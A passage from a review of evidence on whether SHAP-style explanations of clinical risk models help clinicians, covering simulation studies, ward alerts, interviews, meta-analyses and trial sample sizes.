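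| Task | Anaesthetists unaided | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery (198 tasks) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes (523 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But the test accounts only for variation between cases, not between anaesthetists, and five anaesthetists are too few to represent the profession.

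The anaesthetists always saw the score together with the coloured bars explaining it, so the study can't separate their effects. Anyone who ignored the bars and copied the score would have achieved 0.83 and 0.81, better than the group did, so the score alone could account for the whole improvement. Lundberg and colleagues infer that anaesthetists were more likely to be wrong than right when they departed from the score. If so, the bars didn't make them good at spotting the model's errors, although they might have done even worse without the bars.

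The test cases were also unusually clear. For the five-minute task, the researchers used only moments when blood oxygen had been at least 95% for ten minutes and then either fell to 92% or below within five minutes or stayed at 95% or above for another ten. About a third of these moments came before a fall, presumably far more than in ordinary surgery, where false alarms would be a bigger problem.

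The anaesthetists made predictions but didn't choose treatments. Lundberg and colleagues attribute 20% of the predicted risk to drugs and settings that an anaesthetist controls, and suggest that many episodes of hypoxaemia may be preventable. The attributions can't establish this, for the reasons given earlier about causes. They also acknowledge that the model was trained on data from operations in which anaesthetists were already preventing hypoxaemia. A low predicted risk may mean that staff usually intervene in time, so a patient with a low score could still need treatment. The researchers hoped the explanations would help anaesthetists recognise such cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

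The paper calls for trials during live operations. A year later, the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) said the team still planned to refine the system and its interface before hospitals could use it in operating rooms.

### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Unlike a replay on a web page, this setup gave physicians a patient to examine and a nurse to talk to. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a large screen and could then change their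 doses.

The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four of each physician's six were safe and two were unsafe, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The screen showed four explanations at once, modelled on those for reinforcement-learning systems like the one in the earlier vignette study:

- the five most important features, in order
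- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

The researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% doesn't.

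Physicians could reject unsafe advice and still be influenced by it. Their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but the unsafe ones were further from the physicians' first choices.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, for the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked. Fixations on the AI screen averaged 962 when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 and 75, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

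The physicians therefore looked at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but the study doesn't show whether they looked at them more than usual. The researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect such a difference.

Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them more closely might not have revealed the problem. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for many physicians to reject immediately. Festor and colleagues found that physicians didn't look significantly more at the monitor or chart after unsafe advice, possibly because they only compared the recommended dose with the one they had just chosen.

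Gaze is also an uncertain sign of usefulness. Of the four explanations, the past cases drew the most gaze, 6.1 times as much as their area on the screen would predict, but physicians rated their usefulness at only 1.4 out of 4 on average. The list of features, the explanation closest to a SHAP chart, drew the least, at 3.3 times the predicted amount. The past cases contained more text, so physicians may have needed longer to read them. Every physician saw all four explanations, so the simulation can't show what would have happened with the recommendation alone.

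### Alerts on real wards

An alert in a working hospital has to reach someone with time to act on it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, only three of which measured effects on care or patients.

One study followed an alert called TREWS in five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, it included 6,877 patients with sepsis, and adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study didn't randomise how quickly clinicians responded, so they may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose infection was obvious and easier to treat. Comparing quick and slow responses also doesn't show what any part of the display contributed.

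*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* is a before-and-after study of a deep-learning alert. Nurses received the alerts first and passed about 55% of them on to physicians. Patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics promptly, and the paper reports a reduction in mortality. It suggests that sending the alert to nurses helped because they open patients' charts often, and that the alert may have made staff more aware of sepsis. Either effect could reduce deaths even if nobody read an explanation. In a before-and-after study, deaths may also fall because of staff training, a change in the mix of patients or an earlier trend.

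The third was a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% with usual care. Randomisation largely rules out trends and differences between patients as causes of the difference. But the trial tested the whole alert, so it cannot separate the effects of the score, the interruption and whatever appeared on the screen.

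*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial of a warning for low blood pressure during surgery. Patients had low blood pressure for a median of 8.0 minutes with the warning and 32.7 minutes without it. The effect is large, but we cannot tell how much of it came from the warning itself and how much from any reasons given with it.

Accurate risk scores can also have very little effect on care. In ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), emergency patients in Maastricht were randomised to care with or without access to a machine-learning risk score. The score predicted well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, but treatment plans changed for only one of the 644 patients in the group with access. 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1 year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* reports a similar result for alerts showing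 a patient's risk of dying within a year. Prescriptions and referrals to palliative care were similar with and without the alerts, and 27.1% of patients died within the year with alerts, compared with 26.1% without them.

Both trials compared having a score with not having one, so neither can settle whether clinicians are more likely to act on a score when they can see which factors most influenced it.

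*Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a sepsis model that its developers analysed with SHAP and connected to a hospital's record system, where it runs every hour and sends alerts. But developers can use SHAP to check a model without showing clinicians the results, and an explanation can directly affect clinicians' decisions only if they see it.

### A trial that would isolate the explanation

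Researchers could measure the effect of an explanation by randomising patients or clinicians to the same score with or without the explanation. The model, alert threshold and timing would have to be identical in both groups. A search for live trials of this kind found none, although one may exist.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction* shows that a similar design is possible with real surgical patients. Anaesthesia clinicians reviewed patients' records with or without machine-learning predictions, then estimated the risks of death and kidney injury after surgery. Dividing the group that saw predictions into one with explanations and one without would have isolated the effect of the explanations.

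Randomising patients is simple, but one doctor would then treat patients in both groups. A doctor who learns from several explanation charts that the model relies on lactate may apply that to patients whose charts are hidden. Randomising doctors reduces this problem, although patients often change doctors between shifts. Randomising whole wards avoids most of the mixing but requires more patients, because patients in the same ward tend to receive similar care.

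A third group could see the patient's latest lactate, blood pressure and other top features without any attributions. A SHAP chart also shows doctors these values, and that reminder alone might change a decision.

The main obstacle is probably size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

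Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups. The first row below uses rounded rates from the Thai trial, while the other two use invented rates for a modest benefit from an explanation:

| Comparison | Outcome | Rates | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole alert against usual care | Antibiotics within an hour | 68% and 60% | about 560 |
| Score with explanation against score alone | Antibiotics within an hour | 71% and 68% | about 3,700 |
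| Score with explanation against score alone | Death | 14% and 15% | about 19,400 |

A trial could be smaller if it measured decisions instead of deaths, but it would have to distinguish good decisions from bad ones. For a sepsis alert, researchers could count how often clinicians treat patients who turn out to have sepsis and how often they dismiss false alarms. Dismissing false alarms matters a great deal when a model produces many of them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of a widely used commercial sepsis model in which only 12% of alerts were correct.

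### Boosted models published without clinician tests

Many models are never tested with clinicians. In *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, Nguyen and Mittal (2026) developed two boosted models for intensive-care patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They trained the models on 20,058 patients and tested them on 11,475 in an older database from the same hospital.

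The mortality model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.743. At the chosen cut-off, it identified 48% of the patients who died, and 23% of the patients it flagged died. SHAP ranked low urine output as the most important feature, followed by other signs of severe illness. Nguyen and Mittal regard these plausible rankings as support for the model.

The length-of-stay model explained only about 4% of the variation between patients. SHAP still ranked its features, with high temperature and early use of the vasopressor norepinephrine near the top. A plausible list of features is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts well.

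Nguyen and Mittal say they did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use the SHAP output, or whether the models affect decisions or patient outcomes. They also built a web application, which requires users to enter 54 values by hand, and say it should not guide treatment.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported some method of explanation, most often SHAP. Most of the studies used the explanations to rank features across all patients, and few connected the results to treatment decisions, clinicians' behaviour or use on a ward.

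## Comprehension tests, surveys and interviews

Asking clinicians about an explanation takes far less effort than running a trial on a ward. Questionnaires and interviews can show whether clinicians understand and like a chart, and what they think is missing, but they are weaker evidence of what clinicians would do with it. In the vignette experiment on sepsis doses, doctors' ratings of the explanations didn't match their prescribing. However, the sonographers who found explanations helpful did tend to improve.

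### Reading a chart without knowing what it measures

QCancer estimates a patient's risk of cancer using regression rather than an ensemble. In an earlier experiment, a chart of its regression weights did not increase British GPs' trust in the tool or their use of its advice, possibly because they found the chart hard to understand. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested understanding directly in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students at UK universities. The students, who were 22 years old on average, stood in for clinicians.

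The experiment compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which sets one feature to a healthy baseline value, leaves the others alone and measures how much the risk changes. One example patient is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing and a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. Without the difficulty swallowing, the risk would be 1.1%, so that symptom gets 30.8 points. This is easy to explain in words, but unlike SHAP's values, the points don't add up to the prediction. The five features that raise this patient's risk total about 111 points.

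Every student was shown the SHAP explanation as a chart and the Occlusion-1 explanation as either a chart or a list of sentences. After each explanation, they chose the best of four descriptions of what its percentages meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A typical student had about a 24% probability of choosing correctly for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.359).

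When asked for the most important feature, 86% of the students still correctly picked the longest bar on at least three of four charts, so they could rank the features without knowing what the bar lengths measured.

The test may have underestimated how well participants understood SHAP. The right answer was a vague sentence about "representative importance" under different configurations of the other features. One of the wrong answers, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", was nearly correct, since SHAP values divide up the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too difficult.

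Participants rated their own understanding and their trust in each explanation from 0 to 10:

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Understanding, students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |
| Trust, public | 4.82 | 5.06 | 5.41 |
| Trust, students | unclear | 6.03 | 5.66 |

(The paper gives 6.73 for the students' trust in SHAP, but also says that SHAP came last, so the figure is probably a misprint.)

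Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The evidence comes mainly from the public, who felt they understood the text better than a chart with the same content (p = 0.030). Among the students, text and chart did not differ significantly in understanding or trust. The students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart (p = 0.035). Format can't explain this difference, because both were charts. The experiment had no text version of SHAP, so it didn't test whether sentences would have made SHAP easier to understand.

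### Why clinicians like SHAP

Practising clinicians have been more positive about SHAP than these students were. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten specialists at a hospital in Pavia to review real COVID-19 cases. A gradient-boosting ensemble predicted whether each patient needed to be in hospital. The clinicians saw a SHAP chart and a small decision tree fitted around the patient with the AraucanaXAI method. They also saw a Bayesian network, a separate model that represents the links between features as a diagram and needs no post-hoc explanation.

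Clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of the case reviews. Infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors follow in their heads. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked each spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP and more than 30 on the tree.

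Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with at least 72% of the incorrect ones.

This looks like serious over-reliance, but the study can't show that the explanations caused it. Nobody saw the predictions without explanations, and the clinicians didn't record their own decisions first. They also saw all the correct predictions before any of the incorrect ones, which could have increased their confidence in the model. A prediction counted as incorrect if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those patients were probably borderline. The study does show that clinicians can like an explanation and still miss most of the model's errors.

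Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. A random forest used seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. All the interviewees saw the same patient with three explanations:

- a SHAP chart
- a table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to the patient's values that would change the prediction
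- an anchor, a short rule stating which values are enough to produce the prediction.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They liked the colours and bars, which gave them a quick overview. Many thought the anchor added nothing new, since it used only two blood values that they would have checked anyway. The counterfactuals took longer to read, and six participants mistook the alternative scenarios for measurements taken over time.

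Several interviewees also found the SHAP labels and units unclear, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion, but they didn't test whether people then understood the values correctly.

Some interviewees' comments suggest that they misunderstood the explanations. Nine spoke positively about the SHAP chart as a guide to the prediction's accuracy. The chart contains no information about accuracy, because its bars add up to the model's prediction whether or not that prediction is right. One cardiologist would have taken the chart into account when choosing drug doses, although an attribution doesn't show what a drug would do. Another warned of the same danger with the counterfactuals, where a doctor might give a transfusion because the table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin.

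### Features that clinicians cannot judge

The heart specialists had an advantage because they routinely interpret those seven blood values. Thirteen clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany had much more difficulty with a SHAP display for a planned deep-learning tool. The tool is meant to detect early cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and fat, from scans of people with lung cancer. The display listed an invented patient's organ and tissue measurements, such as those of the pancreas, certain muscles and the fat around the torso.

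Seven of the 13 clinicians said they were familiar with the features and five said they were partly familiar, but several knew only the features' names. Ten said they could not use the display to judge whether the prediction was valid. The only two who said they could were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans.

The people best able to check the explanation therefore did not treat the patients. Before seeing it, seven of the 13 had called an explanation essential, partly so they could tell patients why they needed treatment. An oncologist would struggle to do that with a chart about a muscle that oncologists never measure.

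Training might help with an unfamiliar unit, but it is unlikely to turn a palliative care doctor into an expert on scans. Developers could instead choose features that the intended users know, though the model might then lose accuracy. The problem doesn't depend on the type of model, since a boosted ensemble trained on the same measurements would produce bars with the same labels.

### When two explanations conflict

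Computer tests have shown that SHAP and LIME can rank a patient's features differently. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they would think of such a disagreement. The alerts came from an algorithm that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs trigger the hospital's own alarm.

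Participants saw the three main factors that each of two explanation methods listed for two patients. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that later set off the alarm at the top, while the second method didn't list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

The conflict didn't bother the clinicians much. They said they would examine the patient whatever the explanation was, and they cared more about whether the alert was right. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong.

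This makes sense for an alert that only prompts staff to check the patient. However, every alert in the study was correct, so checking was always the right decision. A conflict would matter more if staff had to decide whether to dismiss an alert, or if one method pointed to an infection and the other to bleeding. The study also recorded what people said in an online interview, not what they did at the bedside. An intensive-care nurse with one patient can examine that patient immediately, but a doctor covering several wards at night may have to rely on the chart to decide whom to see first.

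The interviewees expected explanations to be most useful to junior staff, in complicated cases, and when a system was new. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations become less important as clinicians learn from experience whether the alerts are reliable.

### Trust in a system people have only read about

Surveys regularly find that doctors want AI to be understandable. *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* found that 64% of doctors with intensive-care experience fully agreed that the treating physician must always be able to understand an AI's results, and another 23.1% mostly agreed. Such a statement is easy to agree with when it involves no trade-off, and the result doesn't show how much accuracy or time these doctors would give up for an explanation.

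Researchers can also ask clinicians to rate their trust in an AI system they have only read about. Higher ratings for a system described as explainable would suggest that the promise of an explanation appeals to clinicians, but not that a real one would. Clinicians who read that a system explains its decisions can imagine a clearer or more relevant explanation than they would get from using it, which might be a chart of pancreas measurements.

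The size of any such effect would also depend on which descriptions the researchers compared. Going from no explanation to a full one is a big change, whereas going from 85% to 90% accuracy sounds small, even though it removes a third of the errors. Clinicians might take explainability as a sign that the developers were careful, which would raise their trust even if they never opened an explanation.

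Two smaller studies cast some doubt on whether explainability is what wins clinicians' trust. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, although participants consistently asked for explanations to support their own judgement. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians rated three systems described in vignettes. They rated a triage system less explainable than the other two (3.92 against about 4.5) but not significantly less trustworthy. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large differences.

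People asked to rank reasons for trusting a system give their considered opinion about what ought to matter. Changing how the system is described can reveal influences on their trust that they wouldn't mention. Neither method shows whether clinicians trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians' requests are more useful in practice than their trust ratings, because the requests point to specific information that a standard SHAP chart omits. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues surveyed intensive-care and emergency staff about what they wanted in *What Clinicians Want* (2019), and later interviews have produced fairly consistent answers.

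**Factors they can act on.** Ten of the 14 Australian participants wanted alerts to show useful clinical data, such as changes in vital signs, instead of routine facts such as length of stay. Staff already know that a long stay increases the risk of complications, and they can't undo it, even though it may be a good predictor. In Mingels's (2026) reanalysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, the clinicians similarly wanted to know how to use and act on the output, whereas the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures.

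A developer could highlight the features that treatment can change, but the bars still wouldn't show whether changing them would help the patient.

**Reference ranges.** A heart failure nurse in the German interviews said the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. SHAP compares a patient with the reference data, which may consist entirely of sick people. If the average lactate in an intensive-care dataset is 4 and a patient's is 3, the bar may show that lactate lowers the predicted risk, even though 3 is above the normal range. If the normal range were printed beside the bar, the clinician could see that the value is abnormal, and a label describing the reference patients would explain why the bar shows a lower risk.

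One cardiologist said that for several blood values, a steep rise matters more than a single reading. Another wanted to know how far the risk itself had risen, because "83% probability alone tells me little." If a model uses only the latest lactate, a patient whose lactate has risen from 1 to 4 gets the same lactate bar as one whose lactate has fallen from 8 to 4, provided their other values match. A small graph beside the bar could show the clinician the difference, but it could also wrongly suggest that the model had used the trend.

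Six of the Australian participants wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. One doctor asked for "shades of confidence" instead of just a score. A confidence interval for the risk would not show the uncertainty in the explanation's bars, which can change with the reference data or between runs of a sampling method. Showing both kinds of uncertainty would be more honest but would fill the screen, and seven participants asked for explanations that were simple, brief and optional.

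Some clinicians wanted explanations linked to clinical knowledge. Nine of the Australian participants wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account. In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, ten physicians in Bangladesh said that explanations should follow clinical logic and national treatment protocols. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) gave 14 other health professionals in Bangladesh a choice of explanations for predictions of risk in pregnancy. Eleven preferred a combination of SHAP and fuzzy rules (if-then rules with gradual cut-offs) in two cases, and eight preferred it in a third, more complex case. All 14 had less than five years' experience, so more senior staff might choose differently.

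Eight of the German interviewees suggested combining explanations. One proposed showing SHAP by default and the counterfactuals on request. That would keep the first screen simple, but it relies on clinicians knowing when to look further. In Pavia, the two clinicians who thought aloud generally spent enough time on the wrong predictions, according to Bergomi and colleagues, but still agreed with 90% of all the predictions they saw.

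### Could a plausible explanation hide a fault?

The request for a link to clinical knowledge is the riskiest of these requests, because an explanation can match what doctors believe (plausibility) without matching what the model does (faithfulness). A faithful explanation of a faulty model should often look implausible to a clinician, who might then notice the fault.

A small example shows how the warning can disappear. Suppose a model predicts a 45% risk of deterioration for anyone in a monitored bed and 5% for everyone else. It ignores blood pressure completely. Among the reference patients, 40% have a monitored bed and low blood pressure, 40% have neither, 10% have only the bed and 10% have only low blood pressure. The average prediction is 25%, so for a patient with both, the explanation has 20 points to divide:

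| | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored bed | +20 | +14 |
| Low blood pressure | 0 | +6 |

The interventional chart shows the fault. The conditional chart attributes some of the prediction to blood pressure because patients with low blood pressure are usually in monitored beds. If the designers respond to clinicians' requests by showing only medical findings and moving everything else into a bar labelled "other factors", the conditional chart becomes "low blood pressure +6, other factors +14", which looks sensible and still adds up.

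The next patient has low blood pressure but is in an ordinary bed, and the model predicts a 5% risk. A doctor who has learned from earlier charts that the model uses blood pressure may find the low score reassuring, even though the model has failed to detect that the patient is ill.

A plausible explanation can hide a fault, even if every number in it is correct by its own definition. The evidence on how often this would mislead clinicians is indirect. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that experts based their trust on how well an explanation fitted their own knowledge. Lay people tended to base theirs on how faithful the explanation was to the model, though not always to a statistically significant degree. If this applies to risk charts, expertise could make clinicians more likely to trust a plausible chart that hides a fault.

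An explanation that matches clinicians' reasoning doesn't always raise trust, however. In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020), 71% of clinicians' own accounts of the cases were similar to the explanation produced from a Bayesian network. Yet clinicians who saw the explanation did not trust the prediction significantly more than those who saw the prediction alone (p = 0.82). With only ten clinicians, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

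Plausibility also affects how researchers choose their examples. Before the German interviews, two experienced cardiologists checked that the patient case and its explanations were clinically plausible. One interviewee then remarked that the most important blood value was the one they would have guessed. This check is reasonable for an interview about chart design, but it leaves out the odd-looking explanations that would test whether clinicians can spot a fault.

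*Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023) notes that many clinicians in earlier interviews expected a more accurate prediction to come with a correct explanation. Researchers can test this expectation by asking physicians to rate explanations without telling them which predictions were right. If physicians rate the explanations of wrong predictions as highly as those of right ones, a plausible explanation is no reason to believe the prediction.

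A more direct test would be to plant a fault in a model, such as the reliance on monitored beds, and randomise clinicians to see either the faithful chart, which shows the fault, or the edited one, which hides it. The outcome would be how many clinicians notice the fault and stop following the bad predictions. Even the faithful chart might not help much, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did no better when accurate explanations exposed a model's bias.

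Designers can meet most of the requests without taking this risk. They can put normal ranges, trends and the patient's history beside the bars and label them as facts about the patient, not as reasons for the score. The bars should still include the monitored bed, even if it looks unhelpful.

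## Reviews and meta-analyses of the human studies

The experiments on clinicians had conflicting results, and many were small. Reviewers can combine the results by counting how many studies found a benefit or by averaging the effect sizes in a meta-analysis.

### Counting the studies that found a benefit

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which health professionals used AI advice. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance, usually measured as accuracy. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse when the advice came with an explanation.

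This kind of tally, known as vote counting, can mislead because a small study often misses a real effect. Suppose explanations raise accuracy slightly in every setting, and each study has a 30% chance of detecting the increase. Of 13 such studies, about four would report an improvement and nine no effect, even though explanations had raised accuracy in all of them. Adding more studies of the same size wouldn't help, because the share of positive results would stay near 30%. A tally also gives a gain of one percentage point the same weight as a gain of 12.

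If explanations never had an effect, only about one study in 40 would find a significant improvement by chance, so five out of 13 would be extremely unlikely. Two or more findings of harm would also be fairly unlikely, at about 4%. Explanations therefore probably help in some settings and may do harm in others. This assumes that each study tested one planned outcome and that researchers also published disappointing results.

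The study behind one of the five improvements may not belong in the count. Jackson and colleagues also cite it as evidence that explanations of a single case work better than explanations of the model in general. Their description matches the chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, which had no group that saw predictions without explanations.

The review also contains very little about ensembles. Of its 45 studies, 26 used deep learning, 12 used advice the researchers had made up, and only two used traditional machine learning, which would normally include boosted trees. Twenty-nine of the studies used images or video.

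### Averaging the effects

Felix Haag of the University of Bamberg averaged the effects instead of counting them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 publications. In all of them, participants made decisions that were either right or wrong. The studies used different tasks, so Haag expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference:

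$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

- $\bar{x}$ is a group's average share of correct decisions.
- $s$ is the standard deviation of the participants' scores, which measures how widely they vary.
- $J$ is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | Heterogeneity ($I^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
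| Explained AI against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, AI predictions with explanations raise accuracy by about 5.2 points over no support, but by only 0.9 points over predictions alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. The two comparisons draw on different sets of studies, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give an exact split.

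Heterogeneity is the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}$$

Here $k$ is the number of estimates, and $Q$ is the sum of the squared gaps between each estimate and the average, with more weight on precise estimates. If sampling error were the only cause of the gaps, $Q$ would be close to $k-1$. For the comparison with AI alone, $Q$ is 133.48 and $k$ is 68, which gives 50%. The narrow confidence interval is for the average over all these settings, so the effect in any one setting could easily fall outside it.

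Haag found that removing the five most unusual estimates reduced the heterogeneity to 15% and left the average at 0.10. This suggests that explanations add a little in most settings, and that the small average does not come from large gains cancelling out large losses. But removing the estimates furthest from the average necessarily makes the rest more alike.

Feature-attribution explanations, such as SHAP and LIME, had an average effect of 0.11 over AI alone, compared with 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The differences between the three types were not significant. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) also found a small effect over AI alone, but it was not statistically significant.

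### Larger effects in weaker studies

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Examples are unclear randomisation, dropping participants after the experiment and reporting only some of the outcomes. In the comparison with AI alone, studies at higher risk reported larger benefits:

| Risk of bias | Average effect of explanations over AI alone (95% confidence interval) |
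|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

The differences between the three groups are significant (p = 0.02), although only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias. Without those studies, the overall average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. (The middle row contains an inconsistency, because the paper gives p = 0.02 for an effect whose interval includes zero.)

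The true benefit is therefore probably smaller than 0.09, and these data can't rule out that it is zero. The low-risk estimate could also be too high, because Haag rated a study as low risk if its only problem was the lack of a published plan, which many fields don't expect. Without a plan, readers can't tell whether the researchers chose the outcome after seeing the results. However, a test for publication bias, which checks whether imprecise studies report larger effects, found no sign of it.

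The pattern did not appear when the comparison was with no support. The average effect was 0.62 in studies at low risk of bias and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that could be due to chance. A good prediction can help people a great deal, so researchers may find that benefit even in well-run studies.

### Mushrooms, hotel reviews and patients

Most of the people in the meta-analysis were not clinicians. They decided whether mushrooms were edible, hotel reviews were fake or borrowers would repay a loan. The paper doesn't give the share of clinical studies, but its appendix lists only two publications with medical tasks, one on neurological diagnoses and one on insulin doses. It describes only one of the 33 studies as having a medical population.

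The selection rules help explain why. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect the next. Clinical researchers often use that design, since doctors are hard to recruit. Haag also required each task to have a right or wrong answer, which ruled out experiments on drug doses where there is no agreed correct dose, such as the sepsis study by Nagendran and colleagues.

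The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether clinicians benefit more or less than the public. But its result is consistent with the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, where the explanation added little beyond the prediction.

The reviews also share some of their evidence, which makes their agreement less convincing. Jackson and colleagues count the study with a medical population, by Gombolay and colleagues (2024), among the six that found no effect, and Gambetti and colleagues include it in their survey too.

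### What a study of 25 clinicians can detect

Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 clinical evaluations of explanations and found that samples typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. To see what such a study can detect, suppose that 25 clinicians each judge some cases with AI alone and others with explained AI. If their accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in each condition and a correlation of 0.5 between conditions, the change in score from one condition to the other also has a standard deviation of 10 points.

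For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true average difference has to be at least

$$2.8 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{25}} = 5.6 \text{ points}$$

If the researchers split the clinicians into two groups instead, the difference has to be about twice as large. The table also includes 86 clinicians, the median in the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed:

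| Clinicians in the study | Detectable difference, everyone in both conditions | Detectable difference, two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.6 points | 11.2 points |
| 86 | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| about 970 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| about 3,870 | 0.45 points | 0.9 points |

With 25 clinicians in both conditions, the study would have about a 74% chance of detecting a gain of 5.2 points, the average benefit of explained AI over no support. It would have only a 7% chance of detecting a gain of 0.9 points, the average benefit of explained AI over AI alone. A typical clinical evaluation may therefore be large enough to show that an explained prediction helps, but far too small to show whether the explanation contributed.

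Small studies also overestimate the effects they find. In this example, a result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 3.9 points, more than four times the true benefit of 0.9. About one significant result in nine would point in the wrong direction. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, readers will find large and contradictory effects in the literature.

A study of this size is still useful for ruling out large effects. If it found no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.9 to +3.9 points, so a gain of 10 points would be very unlikely. Giving each clinician more cases would narrow the interval, because a score based on many cases depends less on luck, but it would not make 25 volunteers more representative of their profession. Jackson and colleagues therefore required at least 30 participants, which excluded 222 studies, almost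 five times as many as they kept.
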